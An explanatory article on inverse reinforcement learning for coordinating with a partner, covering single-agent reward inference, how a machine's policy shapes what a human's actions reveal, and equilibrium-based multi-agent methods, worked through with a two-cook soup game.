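# Inferring a Partner's Objectives from Its Behaviour in Order to Coordinate with It

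## What is reward learning, and why use it to coordinate with a partner?

Reward learning means estimating what an agent wants from evidence about its preferences. The evidence can be answers to questions, corrections or ratings, but much of the research concerns ordinary behaviour. A machine watches a person act and infers which goals would make those actions sensible. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Standard reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, and searches for behaviour that makes the total large over time. IRL starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function.

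A person and a machine share a kitchen. The person wants either soup or a salad, and only the person knows which. When the person lifts a large pot out of the cupboard, soup becomes more likely, and a machine that infers this can start on the onions without waiting for an instruction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises such situations as a cooperative game between a human and a robot, also called an assistance game. Both players receive the human's reward, but the robot does not know at first what that reward is.

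### States, policies and responses

A *state* describes everything that affects what happens next, such as where the pot is, how many onions are still whole, and who is standing at the sink. In each state an agent picks an *action*, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "with onions on the board, pick up the knife with probability 0.8". The *reward function* might give 10 for soup on the table and −1 for every minute that passes. The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of its rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker.

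A *Markov game* is an MDP with several agents. The agents act in a shared state, the next state depends on all of their actions, and each agent has its own reward function or shares a common one. If the policies of all but one agent are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP, called its *induced environment*, in which the other agents' behaviour is part of the transition dynamics.

An agent's *best response* is the policy that earns it the most, given the policies of the others. If the machine always chops, the person's best response is to see to the pot. People do not choose the best action every time, though, so most of the methods in this field assume a *soft response*, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

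$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a')\big)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the agent favours higher-value actions. If fetching the pot is worth 2 to the person and fetching the salad bowl is worth 1, the person fetches the pot 50% of the time with β = 0, 73% with β = 1, and more than 99% with β = 5. An agent that behaves this way is also called "Boltzmann-rational".

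Two further definitions cover the case where all agents respond to one another. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Suppose the kitchen has two jobs, chopping and stirring, and both cooks get a reward of 1 if both jobs get done and 0 otherwise. It is then a Nash equilibrium for the person to chop and the machine to stir. A *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE) is a set of policies in which every agent plays a soft response to the others. In the same kitchen with β = 4, there is a QRE in which the person chops about 98% of the time and the machine stirs about 98% of the time. Swapping the jobs gives an equally good equilibrium of each kind, so the cooks still have to settle who does which job even though they share the same reward.

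### Inferring the reward of a single agent

The oldest of the standard formulations takes the observed behaviour to be optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Write the reward as a vector $R$ with one entry per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy and $P_a$ the matrix for an agent that takes action $a$ everywhere. The long-run value of each state under the observed policy is then $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, and the policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

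$$(P_\pi-P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0 .$$

Each row of this inequality covers one state and requires that the action the agent took there lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those action $a$ would have led to. The current state's reward does not appear in the comparison because the agent collects it whichever action it takes. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from this observation.

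Many reward functions pass the test, and some of them are useless. If the reward is the same constant in every state, all states have the same long-run value, and the left-hand side is zero for any policy. A person who collects five points a minute regardless of what happens has no reason to prefer cooking to doing nothing, so a constant reward is consistent with either behaviour. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. Their heuristic is to choose, from the rewards that pass, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from its alternatives, which a linear program can do efficiently. The heuristic selects a reward but adds no evidence, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward.

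Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a machine can perform nearly as well as an expert without resolving the ambiguity. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, which in driving might include whether the car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. Two policies with the same expected discounted total of every feature then earn the same return, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose feature totals are close to the expert's. This guarantees nearly the expert's performance, though they note that the algorithm may never recover the expert's true reward. That is good enough for a machine that will replace the driver. The guarantee is much less useful to a helper in a kitchen, because the helper will do things that the person never did, and the wrong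 weights can make it choose those actions badly.

Matching features leaves a choice of its own, because many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved it by taking the distribution over paths that matches the observed totals and is otherwise as random as possible. Where actions have certain outcomes, this distribution has a simple form. If $f_\zeta$ is the vector of feature counts along a path ζ and θ is the vector of reward weights, then

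$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a higher reward makes a path exponentially more likely. The learner then chooses the weights that make the observed paths most probable, and the gradient it has to climb is

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta ,$$

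the observed feature counts minus the counts that the present weights would lead one to expect. Say the person visits the stove on nine evenings out of ten, while the present weights predict four out of ten. The gap is positive, so the learner raises the weight on the stove, computes afresh how an agent with the new weights would behave, and compares again. It stops when the gap closes. Most of the computing time goes into the middle step, because each update means solving a planning problem.

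In a world with chance in it the path formula needs care. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that carrying it over naively makes the modelled agent risk-seeking: a shortcut that sometimes ends very well gets a high probability, as if the agent could choose its luck. The causal version of the method conditions each action only on what the agent knows when it acts. It computes values backwards in time,

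$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a),$$

and gives each action the probability $\exp(Q(s,a)-V(s))$. This is the soft response with β = 1, for an agent that allows for its own later noise, and the gradient is again a gap between observed and expected counts. The correction has particular force for shared tasks. To the person, a machine that moves unpredictably is one more source of chance, and a learner that ignored this would credit the person with choosing what the machine did.

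Both versions return a single set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the whole range of candidates instead. They start from a prior probability for each reward function $R$ and treat every observed pair of state and action $(s_i,a_i)$ as evidence:

$$P(R\mid \text{observations})\;\propto\;P(R)\,\exp\Big(\beta\sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)\Big)\Big/Z(R).$$

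$Q^*$ is the return from an action when the agent acts optimally afterwards, and $Z(R)$ normalises the choice probabilities. In the kitchen, suppose soup and salad are equally likely beforehand. If the person wants soup, fetching the pot is worth 2 and fetching the bowl is worth 1. If the person wants salad, these values are swapped. With β = 1, seeing the person fetch the pot raises the probability of soup from 50% to 73%, and a second, equally informative action raises it to 88%. The constant reward is a less plausible explanation here than it was under strict optimality. It makes pot and bowl equally likely, so it gives a probability of only 50% to a choice that has a probability of 73% under the soup reward, and each such choice makes it less likely relative to the soup reward. Adding a constant to the soup reward changes none of these probabilities, so that part of the ambiguity remains.

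The Bayesian form is computationally demanding. Ramachandran and Amir tested theirs on randomly generated problems of 10 to 1,000 states, where it recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet shown the approach working outside small, relatively simple environments. The approach also assumes that the demonstrator's policy stays the same throughout and does not change with what the demonstrator has seen before, and a partner can easily break this assumption. For example, a cook who takes the knife back after noticing that the machine chops badly has changed her policy, though she still wants the same dinner.

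How one models noisy choice measurably affects predictions even for people acting alone. If three routes to a destination are equally good and two share their first turn, a model that spreads probability over whole paths gives each route a third. A model that spreads it over actions, as Ramachandran and Amir's does, gives 50% to the route with its own first turn and 25% to each of the others. Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models using over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. They learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted routes for the remaining 7,403, given where each trip began and ended. The path model's predictions overlapped with 78.8% of the distance driven, the action model's with 77.3%, and the fastest route with 72.4%. The path model's lead over the action model is small,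 but Ziebart and colleagues report that it is statistically significant.

### Reward or policy

A machine could learn the person's policy directly instead of inferring a reward. Behavioural cloning does this with supervised learning, training a model to predict the person's action from the state. But in a shared task, the machine should seldom do what the person does. If the person is stirring soup, a machine that copies them will reach for the spoon too. It would often be more useful doing a different job, such as laying the table, and there may be no demonstration of that job to copy. With an estimate of the reward, the machine can work out what it should do itself to help get the soup made.

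A learned model of a person's policy is more useful for predicting the person than for imitating them. If the machine can predict that the person will stir for the next five minutes, it can plan around that. But planning also requires a goal, and if the goal is the person's, predicting their movements doesn't supply it. The choice between learning a policy and learning a reward therefore depends largely on what information the machine already has. A policy model is enough if the machine has the recipe and needs to predict only where the person will stand, but if it's unclear what dish the person is making, the machine has to infer something about the reward, even if only roughly.

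The other main argument for rewards is that they carry over to new situations. If the onions have run out tonight, a record of past evenings may not show what the person does without them, but a reward that values soup suggests using leeks. Ramachandran and Amir note that an agent with the reward can compute a new policy whenever the environment changes, and Abbeel and Ng observe that repeating an expert's trajectory on a motorway would fail because the traffic is different each time. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, add that for teams, policies alone make it hard to tell whether poor cooperation comes from members wanting different things.

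Abbeel and Ng base their argument on reinforcement learning's presupposition that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, which is an assumption of the field rather than a measured result. The taxi study provides more concrete evidence, since a single set of weights covered trips to many different destinations. But every competing method in that study also predicted routes from costs, so the comparison does not show how well a copied policy would have done.

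A policy model has the advantage of needing no account of why people act. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that cloning can reproduce behaviour without a model of the environment. The IRL methods above need both that model and a theory of choice, and errors in either lead to errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a person always takes the same blunt knife out of habit. A policy model will predict this correctly without inferring a reason. An IRL learner that models only reward and noise is likely to conclude that the person values the blunt knife, and a machine acting on that conclusion will fetch it for them. Inferred rewards can also be unreliable in new situations, where they were supposed to be more useful than a copy. Gleave and Toyer's account of the ambiguity shows that rewards that agree on everything the demonstrator did can recommend different actions in states the demonstrator never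 reached. They note that asking the person to compare outcomes can settle such cases, but this takes more mental effort from the person.

A policy model is probably the safer choice when the same two partners repeat a routine in the same kitchen. The extra assumptions of IRL are worth the risk when the machine has a different job from the person's and has no information about what the job is for.

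*Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning*, by Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, extended the problem to several agents in 2010. Early work of this kind used a central controller to coordinate traffic routing. According to Wu and colleagues, its learning step treated each agent's teammates as part of the environment. This leaves out the agents' expectations about each other, which a human observer would take for granted. *Computational Rationalization*, a paper on inferring utilities in multi-agent settings, stresses that a player in a game has to speculate about what the others will do. For example, a person who leaves the onions alone may dislike onions or may simply expect the machine to chop them.

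## How does a partner's response change what its actions reveal?

Single-agent IRL treats the observed agent as planning in one fixed environment. When a cook shares her kitchen with a machine, her best plan changes whenever the machine's behaviour does, so to infer her reward, an observer has to know or guess what machine behaviour she was responding to.

### The machine as part of the human's environment

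Call the machine agent 1, with actions $a$ and policy $\pi_1$, and the human agent 2, with actions $b$. Suppose that the machine keeps to $\pi_1$ and that the human knows this policy. She can't tell which action the machine will take next, but she knows how likely each one is, so she plans with the average:

$$P_1(s'\mid s,b)=\sum_a \pi_1(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

If the reward depends on the machine's action as well as on hers, she averages it in the same way:

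$$r_1(s,b)=\sum_a \pi_1(a\mid s)\,r(s,a,b).$$

These two averages define her induced environment, and the rest of the problem stays as it was.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) uses the average over transitions. In its setting, the machine commits to a policy at the start of each episode and the human sees that policy before she responds, an order of play called a Stackelberg game. The reward depends only on the state, so it needs no averaging. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games without states, where only the average over rewards matters.

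One of Kleine Büning and colleagues' test problems shows how the transitions alone can change what an action reveals. Two agents steer a cart through a grid that holds rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and only the human knows where the rewards are. At each step the machine unlocks two doors and the human picks a direction. If she picks a locked door, the cart stays where it is. Suppose she can go for only one reward, and the door to the 2 is always open but the machine unlocks the door to the 3 only one step in ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the door to the 3 until it opens is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.58, so she does better to take the 2. An observer who thinks both doors are open will conclude that she values the smaller reward more. Kleine Büning and colleagues also applied one Bayesian IRL method to an agent's paths through three different mazes, and got three different estimates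 of the same reward.

The correction to the likelihood is small on paper. For a record of states and human actions $(s_t,b_t)$ and a soft response with inverse temperature β, an observer who treats the human as if she were alone uses

$$L_{\text{alone}}(r)=\prod_t \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s_t,b_t;r)\big)}{\sum_{b'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s_t,b';r)\big)},$$

and an observer who models her response uses

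$$L_{\text{response}}(r)=\prod_t \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*_{\pi_1}(s_t,b_t;r)\big)}{\sum_{b'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*_{\pi_1}(s_t,b';r)\big)}.$$

The difference is the subscript, since $Q^*$ is the best return available in an environment without the machine and $Q^*_{\pi_1}$ is the best return available in the induced environment. Once the observer has computed $P_1$ and $r_1$, the single-agent algorithms run as before. If the machine has used several policies, the observer computes a separate $Q^*_{\pi_1}$ for each one and multiplies the likelihoods. The same reward $r$ has to account for her behaviour in all of these environments.

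An observer can also get the right transitions by accident. If the machine never changes its policy, an observer who estimates the transition probabilities from recorded play is estimating $P_1$. This does no harm when the reward depends only on the state. But Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) point out in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* that when the reward depends on both agents' actions, single-agent IRL can recover only the average $r_1$. That average mixes what the human wants with the policy the machine was following, so it stops being valid when the machine's policy changes.

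### Onion soup or tomato soup

A human and a machine are cooking together. Each fetches one ingredient at the same moment, and they get soup only if both fetch the same one. The human values onion soup at 1, tomato soup at 3 and no soup at 0, and she plays a soft response with β = 1. The machine fetches onions with probability 0.9.

Fetching onions is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to the human, and fetching tomatoes is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Under a soft response with β = 1, the difference of 0.6 is her log-odds of fetching onions rather than tomatoes, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. She therefore fetches onions about 65% of the time, although she would much rather have tomato soup.

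An observer who ignores the machine treats each trip to the larder as a choice between soups. The observer then infers from the log-odds of 0.6 that onion soup is worth 0.6 more to her than tomato soup, when it is worth 2 less.

An observer who models her response writes $x$ for the value of onion soup and $y$ for the value of tomato soup, and gets one equation:

$$0.9x-0.1y=0.6 .$$

The true values (1, 3) satisfy it, but so do (2/3, 0), which would make tomato soup worthless to her, and (3/4, 3/4), which would make her indifferent. More rounds with the same machine policy would give a more precise estimate of the 65%, but every pair on the line would still fit.

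Now let the machine fetch onions with probability 0.5. The human's log-odds for onions become 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, and she fetches onions 27% of the time. This gives a second equation,

$$0.5x-0.5y=-1 ,$$

and only (1, 3) satisfies both. If her values had been (2/3, 0), she would have fetched onions 58% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the observer knows β and that no soup has a value of 0. An observer who doesn't know β learns only that tomato soup is worth three times as much as onion soup, and one who doesn't know the value of no soup learns only how much better each soup is than none. Real frequencies are also noisy. With 100 rounds under each policy, the standard errors are about 0.27 for onion soup and 0.57 for tomato soup, which is still small enough to tell which she prefers.

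Misreading her greatly reduces the pair's earnings. If the machine commits to onions, she joins it 73% of the time and they earn about 0.73 per round. If it commits to tomatoes, she joins it 95% of the time and they earn about 2.86. The observer who ignored the machine would choose onions and then see little evidence of a mistake. Earnings would rise slightly, from 0.69 under the old policy to 0.73. The human would also fetch onions more often, which by the same faulty reasoning would raise the apparent advantage of onion soup from 0.6 to 1. An observer who modelled her response but had settled on (2/3, 0) would also commit to onions, but would expect her to fetch them 66% of the time. Given enough rounds, that observer could detect the error because she would actually fetch them 73% of the time.

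Bergerault and colleagues prove that, under a single policy, this kind of ambiguity can persist however long the observer watches. For any one policy of the leader, the agent that commits first, they construct two possible rewards for the other agent, the follower. Under both, the follower chooses each of two actions exactly half the time, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which reward it has. The leader earns 1 whenever the follower takes one particular action. To encourage that action, the leader should shift its policy in opposite directions under the two rewards. With an inverse temperature of 1, any commitment the leader makes falls at least 0.11 short of the best available under one of the two rewards. The same difficulty arises in the soup game, where the agents share a reward, because (1, 3) calls for tomatoes and (2/3, 0) for onions. In both cases, it helps if the machine changes its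 own policy and observes how its partner behaves under the new one.

The order of moves also matters. The averages are for a human who acts without seeing the machine's current choice. If she looks first, she fetches onions 73% of the time when the machine has taken onions and tomatoes 95% of the time when it has taken tomatoes. Over all rounds she then fetches onions 66% of the time, almost exactly as often as when she couldn't see. An observer who recorded only the totals could hardly tell whether she had looked. Recording the choices in pairs would let the observer work out both values from a single machine policy, because her log-odds of matching the machine are 1 in the onion rounds and 3 in the tomato rounds.

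### Four models of the partner

An observer can treat the human as acting alone, as responding to a policy that the observer knows, as one of several players who all respond to each other, or as someone who considers what the observer will infer when choosing her actions. The table applies each model to the first record from the soup game, in which the machine fetches onions 90% of the time and the human 65%. All four models also require a value for β or a way to estimate it.

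| Model of the human | What the observer must know | What the 65% then implies | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if alone | How the environment works without the machine | Onion soup is worth 0.6 more than tomato soup | The observer mistakes adaptation to the machine for a preference |
| Responding to a known policy | The machine's policy, and that the human knows it too | Tomato soup is worth nine times the value of onion soup, minus 6 | One policy may leave opposite preferences open; the human may have misjudged the machine |
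| In mutual response | How both players behave, and how each reasons about the other | Onion soup is worth about 0 and tomato soup about −6, if the machine shares her reward | One player may not be responding at all, or may reason less far than an equilibrium requires |
| Responding to what the observer will infer | How the human expects the machine to interpret her actions | Possibly a deliberate request for onion soup | The observer finds messages in ordinary behaviour |

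Modelling the human as if she were acting alone can work well when she can correct the machine at every moment. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, built a system that helps a person steer a robot arm with joysticks. They modelled the person as acting "without knowledge of assistance". They also noticed a problem with a common shortcut, which is to infer the person's goal from where the arm started and where it is now. If the robot has itself moved the arm towards a cup, that movement is treated as evidence that the person wants the cup, so the robot becomes more confident and moves further. Javdani and colleagues therefore counted only the person's own inputs as evidence. That precaution would not help the observer in the soup game, who already looks only at the human's choices, because the machine influences those choices.

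Ten people with robotics experience used the system to pick up objects. They were faster and gave less input than with a standard method that predicts one goal and then blends in assistance for it. Yet some of them did adapt to the help. One let the robot do most of the work and never pushed the joystick along one of the arm's three axes, because the assistance always covered that direction. Someone steering alone could not have reached the objects that way. So the assumption was false for at least some users, though the system still saved them time. The system's errors probably did little harm because a user could see the arm going wrong and correct it at once, whereas a cook who has already fetched the wrong ingredient has lost the round.

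Modelling the human as responding to a known policy removes the error in the soup game, but she plans around what she believes about the machine, and she can be wrong. Suppose that she hasn't noticed the machine's habit and thinks it picks at random. She will fetch onions 27% of the time. An observer who assumes she is responding to the true probability of 0.9, and who knows that onion soup is worth 1 to her, will calculate that tomato soup is worth 19. Kleine Büning and colleagues avoid the problem by having the machine reveal its policy before each episode, and leave for future work the case where the human only watches what the machine does.

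Often nobody announces a policy, so the observer has to estimate one. In Wu and colleagues' method, each learner runs single-agent IRL for one team member while reasoning about how the others will behave. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a learner that instead trains a "marginalized" critic for each agent, which estimates how good that agent's actions are after averaging over the other agents' actions. Both approaches keep the basic structure of the induced environment, so errors in the model of the other agents carry over into the inferred reward.

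An observer who assumes that players respond to each other can use every player's behaviour as evidence. Lin and colleagues compared a multi-agent method that makes this assumption with a single-agent method, using a simulated football game on a grid of 20 squares in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They gave both methods the complete policies of both players. The single-agent method required only that player A's policy be optimal against B's. The multi-agent method also required B's policy to be optimal against A's, which further constrained the same unknown reward because A's reward determines B's in such a game. The multi-agent estimates were much closer to the true rewards. When two evenly matched players competed, each using one set of estimates, the player with the multi-agent rewards won between 62% and 100% of the decided games, depending on the setting. The single-agent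 method already had the opponent's policy, so the experiment compared assuming mutual response with assuming response to a known policy. It therefore provides little evidence about how much worse the estimates would be if the observer ignored the opponent altogether. The simulated players were also in equilibrium by design, so the multi-agent method's assumption was true.

When the assumption is false, the additional evidence misleads the inference. Suppose an outsider watching the soup game assumes that the machine, like the human, plays a soft response with β = 1 and shares her reward. The outsider must then treat the machine's 90% as evidence of a preference too. Solving for values that explain both cooks gives roughly 0 for onion soup and −6 for tomato soup, though the machine may just have been following a fixed routine. Even players who are in equilibrium can reveal very little. If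 both cooks always fetch onions, neither gains by switching alone, whatever the value of tomato soup, as long as onion soup is no worse than none. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that observing a single Nash equilibrium can misrepresent the underlying game, and they turn to games with noisy choices, in which the equilibrium is unique. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) criticises equilibrium-based methods for assuming that everyone reasons about everyone else without limit, and instead estimates how far each person's reasoning goes.

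In all these models the machine's policy stays put while the human acts. A machine that learns during the task changes its behaviour because of what she does, and she may take this into account. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, found that ten people steering a robot arm gave fewer inputs when a screen showed them how likely the robot thought each goal was. The researchers adjusted the robot's learning rule accordingly. For a person with goal θ who gives an input $u$ in state $s$, they had modelled the cost as the change in distance to the goal plus the effort $\lVert u\rVert$. With the screen on, they multiply the effort by $p(\theta)$, the probability on display:

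$$C(s,u,\theta)=d(s+u,\theta)-d(s,\theta)+p(\theta)\,\lVert u\rVert .$$

The probability of an input falls exponentially with its cost, and effort now adds less to that cost when the robot has the goal wrong. Take two goals in opposite directions and a push of size $m$ straight towards one of them. Under the old rule, the push shifts the log-odds towards that goal by $2\beta m$. Under the new rule, it shifts them by $2.6\beta m$ if the screen showed a 20% probability for that goal, and by $1.4\beta m$ if it showed 80%. A push against the robot's stated belief is therefore stronger evidence than a push that agrees with it. Twelve people tried the new rule on three kitchen tasks and needed fewer inputs than with the old one. The new method also gives the robot more control whenever the person lets go, so the trial doesn't show how much of the reduction came from better inference.

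A person can also act in order to teach. The cook who wants tomato soup might fetch tomatoes 80% of the time while the machine is still fetching onions, accepting some failed soups so that it learns. If the machine takes this for an ordinary response, and knows that onion soup is worth 1 to her, it will estimate that tomato soup is worth about 23. That is far too high, but the machine will still switch to tomatoes. The opposite mistake is worse here, because a machine that expects to be taught may take the original 65% as a deliberate request for onions and commit to the wrong soup. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves more generally that in any game where human and robot share a payoff, a robot that interprets the human literally is more robust to being wrong about whether she is teaching.

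## How are rewards inferred when all players are assumed to be in equilibrium?

Suppose a machine watches two people cook together for a few weeks before it replaces one of them. The cooks keep adapting to each other, and neither announces a policy that would show the machine what the other was responding to. The machine can instead assume that the cooks have reached an equilibrium, in which each plays a best response, or a soft response, to what the other actually does. Each cook's recorded behaviour then gives the machine the other's induced environment. The machine looks for rewards that make both cooks' behaviour sensible at once, and it doesn't need to know who adapted to whom.

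The inferred rewards depend heavily on the kind of equilibrium. In a version of the soup game played by two people, both value onion soup at $x$ and tomato soup at $y$, and the true values are again 1 and 3. In the record, each cook fetches onions in 75% of rounds, independently of the other.

### One controller and a joint reward

The simplest assumption is that the team behaves like one large agent. In 2010, Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues modelled the team this way, with a central controller that chooses every agent's actions to maximise a joint reward. Ng and Russell's optimality test then applies, except that an "action" is now a combination of actions, one for each agent. The observer needs the team's joint policy and a model of the environment, and looks for rewards under which no other combination would have been better.

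For the two cooks, the only rewards that pass this test are $x=y=0$, which are useless because a constant reward explains any behaviour. The cooks fetch different ingredients in 37.5% of rounds and get nothing. A controller would allow that only if neither soup were worth more than 0, and it would allow the successful rounds only if neither were worth less than 0. The test works better on a well-coordinated team. If both cooks had always fetched onions, it would show that onion soup is worth at least as much as tomato soup. The test also takes much more computation as teams grow, since ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million combinations of actions.

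### Nash and correlated equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither cook can gain by changing alone. A cook who sometimes fetches onions and sometimes tomatoes must then find them equally good, given what the other cook does:

$$0.75x=0.25y,\qquad\text{so}\qquad y=3x .$$

This is the right ratio, even though the cooks fetch onions three times as often as tomatoes. Each cook's frequencies have to leave the other indifferent between the two ingredients, so both fetch the ingredient of the less valuable soup more often. The frequencies don't determine the scale of the rewards. They don't determine the sign either, because two cooks who disliked both soups could settle on the same frequencies. An observer who assumes Nash equilibrium can infer much less when play is regular, as in the earlier case of two cooks who always fetch onions.

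The cooks might also coordinate through a shared signal, such as a shopping list by the door. In a *correlated equilibrium* the signal suggests an action to each player, and no player gains by departing from the suggestion. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are independent. Say that in 100 rounds both cooks fetch onions 60 times and both fetch tomatoes 20 times. In 5 rounds the first cook fetches onions and the second tomatoes, and in 15 it is the other way round. In the 65 rounds in which the first cook fetched onions, always switching to tomatoes would have earned her $5y$ instead of $60x$, so $y\le 12x$. In the other 35, switching to onions would have earned her $15x$ instead of $20y$, so $y\ge 0.75x$. The same reasoning for the second cook gives $y\le 4x$ and $y\ge 0.25x$. Together,

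$$0.75x\le y\le 4x .$$

Because the cooks share a reward, the second cook's behaviour lowers the upper limit from $12x$ to $4x$. The true values satisfy this limit, but so do values that make the two soups equally good.

*Computational Rationalization* (2011) extends this reasoning to players whose behaviour only roughly fits an equilibrium. It covers games that the players finish in one move, with utilities that are weighted sums of known features. The input is a list of observed outcomes. The *regret* of a pattern of play σ under weights $w$ is the most that any player could gain on average by following a rule such as "whenever you would fetch onions, fetch tomatoes instead". The observer doesn't know the weights and so looks for a predicted pattern $\hat\sigma$ that has no more regret than the observed pattern $\tilde\sigma$ under any weights at all:

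$$R(\hat\sigma,w)\le R(\tilde\sigma,w)\quad\text{for every } w .$$

If the condition failed for some weights, players with those weights could prefer their old behaviour to the predicted one. The condition covers infinitely many weights, but the paper proves that it is equivalent to a finite set of linear constraints. Many patterns satisfy those constraints, and the method picks the most random one, as maximum entropy IRL does for a single agent. This pattern has the smallest worst-case prediction error of them all, measured by log-loss. It can be computed efficiently by solving the dual problem, whose variables act as utility weights, so the observer also gets an estimated reward. A second version of the program predicts play in a new game that has the same features. That could be useful to a helper whose kitchen has changed, though the method as stated does not model states or the passage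 of time.

Most shared tasks unfold over time. The football experiment by Lin, Beling and Cogill used Nash equilibrium in a game with states, in which one player's gain was the other's loss. Such games have a convenient property. They can have several equilibria, but all of them give each player the same value, so it matters less which one the players have reached. Cooperative games have no such property, as the soup game shows. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, dealt with two-player games in which the players' interests may partly coincide. They treated five cases separately:

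- cooperative strategies that maximise the total value of the game
- correlated equilibria that also maximise total value
- Nash equilibria that also maximise total value
- adversarial equilibria, in which a change of policy by one player can't hurt the other
- coordination equilibria, in which each player gets the most that the game can give it

For cooperative strategies, one method is to describe the set of rewards that would make the observed pair of policies optimal, then choose from that set with a Bayesian method. For correlated equilibria, rewards can be inferred by solving a linear program whose constraints hold exactly when the observed policies form such an equilibrium. Nash equilibria can be treated in a similar way. These methods were tested on small grid worlds.

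Requiring the highest total value narrows the choice of equilibrium, but it can mislead the observer when the players are stuck in a worse one. If the true values are 1 for onions and 3 for tomatoes, two cooks who each fetch onions 75% of the time earn 0.75 per round, but would earn 3 if both always fetched tomatoes. An observer who assumes they have found the best equilibrium would therefore reject the true values.

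### Soft equilibrium and adversarial learning

Under a Nash equilibrium nobody ever takes an inferior action, and one slip by a real cook contradicts that. A quantal response equilibrium allows for slips, but it is awkward to fit to data. With β = 1 and the true soup values, the probability $p$ that a cook fetches onions has to satisfy

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(3-4p)},$$

because each cook responds to the other's noise as well. The solution is about 6%. The observer would have to solve such equations again for every candidate reward, and there may be more than one solution. With β = 4 the same game has an equilibrium in which both cooks fetch onions about 97% of the time and another in which they almost never do.

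Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace this equilibrium with one that is easier to work with. In their model, the agents take turns revising their actions. Each agent looks at the others' current actions and picks its own with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda r_i)$, where λ plays the role of β. If the agents continue long enough, the frequencies of their joint actions converge to a unique distribution, which Yu and colleagues call a *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium*. For a game with several time steps, Yu and colleagues construct the equilibrium backwards from the last step, using long-run values in place of immediate rewards.

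When the agents share a reward $r$, the distribution in a one-move game is proportional to $\exp(\lambda r)$. With λ = 1, the two cooks both fetch tomatoes in 81% of rounds and both fetch onions in 11%, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 4%. Under the quantal response equilibrium with the same amount of noise, both fetch onions in fewer than 1% of rounds. The results differ because the imagined cooks in the first distribution react to what the other is already holding. This fits partners who can see each other better than it fits the original soup game, where the cooks choose simultaneously.

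The joint distribution generally has no closed formula, so Yu and colleagues fit rewards to data using a *pseudolikelihood*, which multiplies the probabilities of each agent's action given the others' actions. In 1,000 rounds the cooks would fetch onions together about 110 times and tomatoes together about 810 times, with about 40 mismatches of each kind. When one cook has onions, the other's log-odds of also fetching onions are $\log(110/40)\approx 1$. When one has tomatoes, the other's log-odds of also fetching tomatoes are $\log(810/40)\approx 3$. The observer thus recovers both values without summing over all joint actions. Yu and colleagues prove that this estimate approaches the full-likelihood estimate as the number of demonstrations grows.

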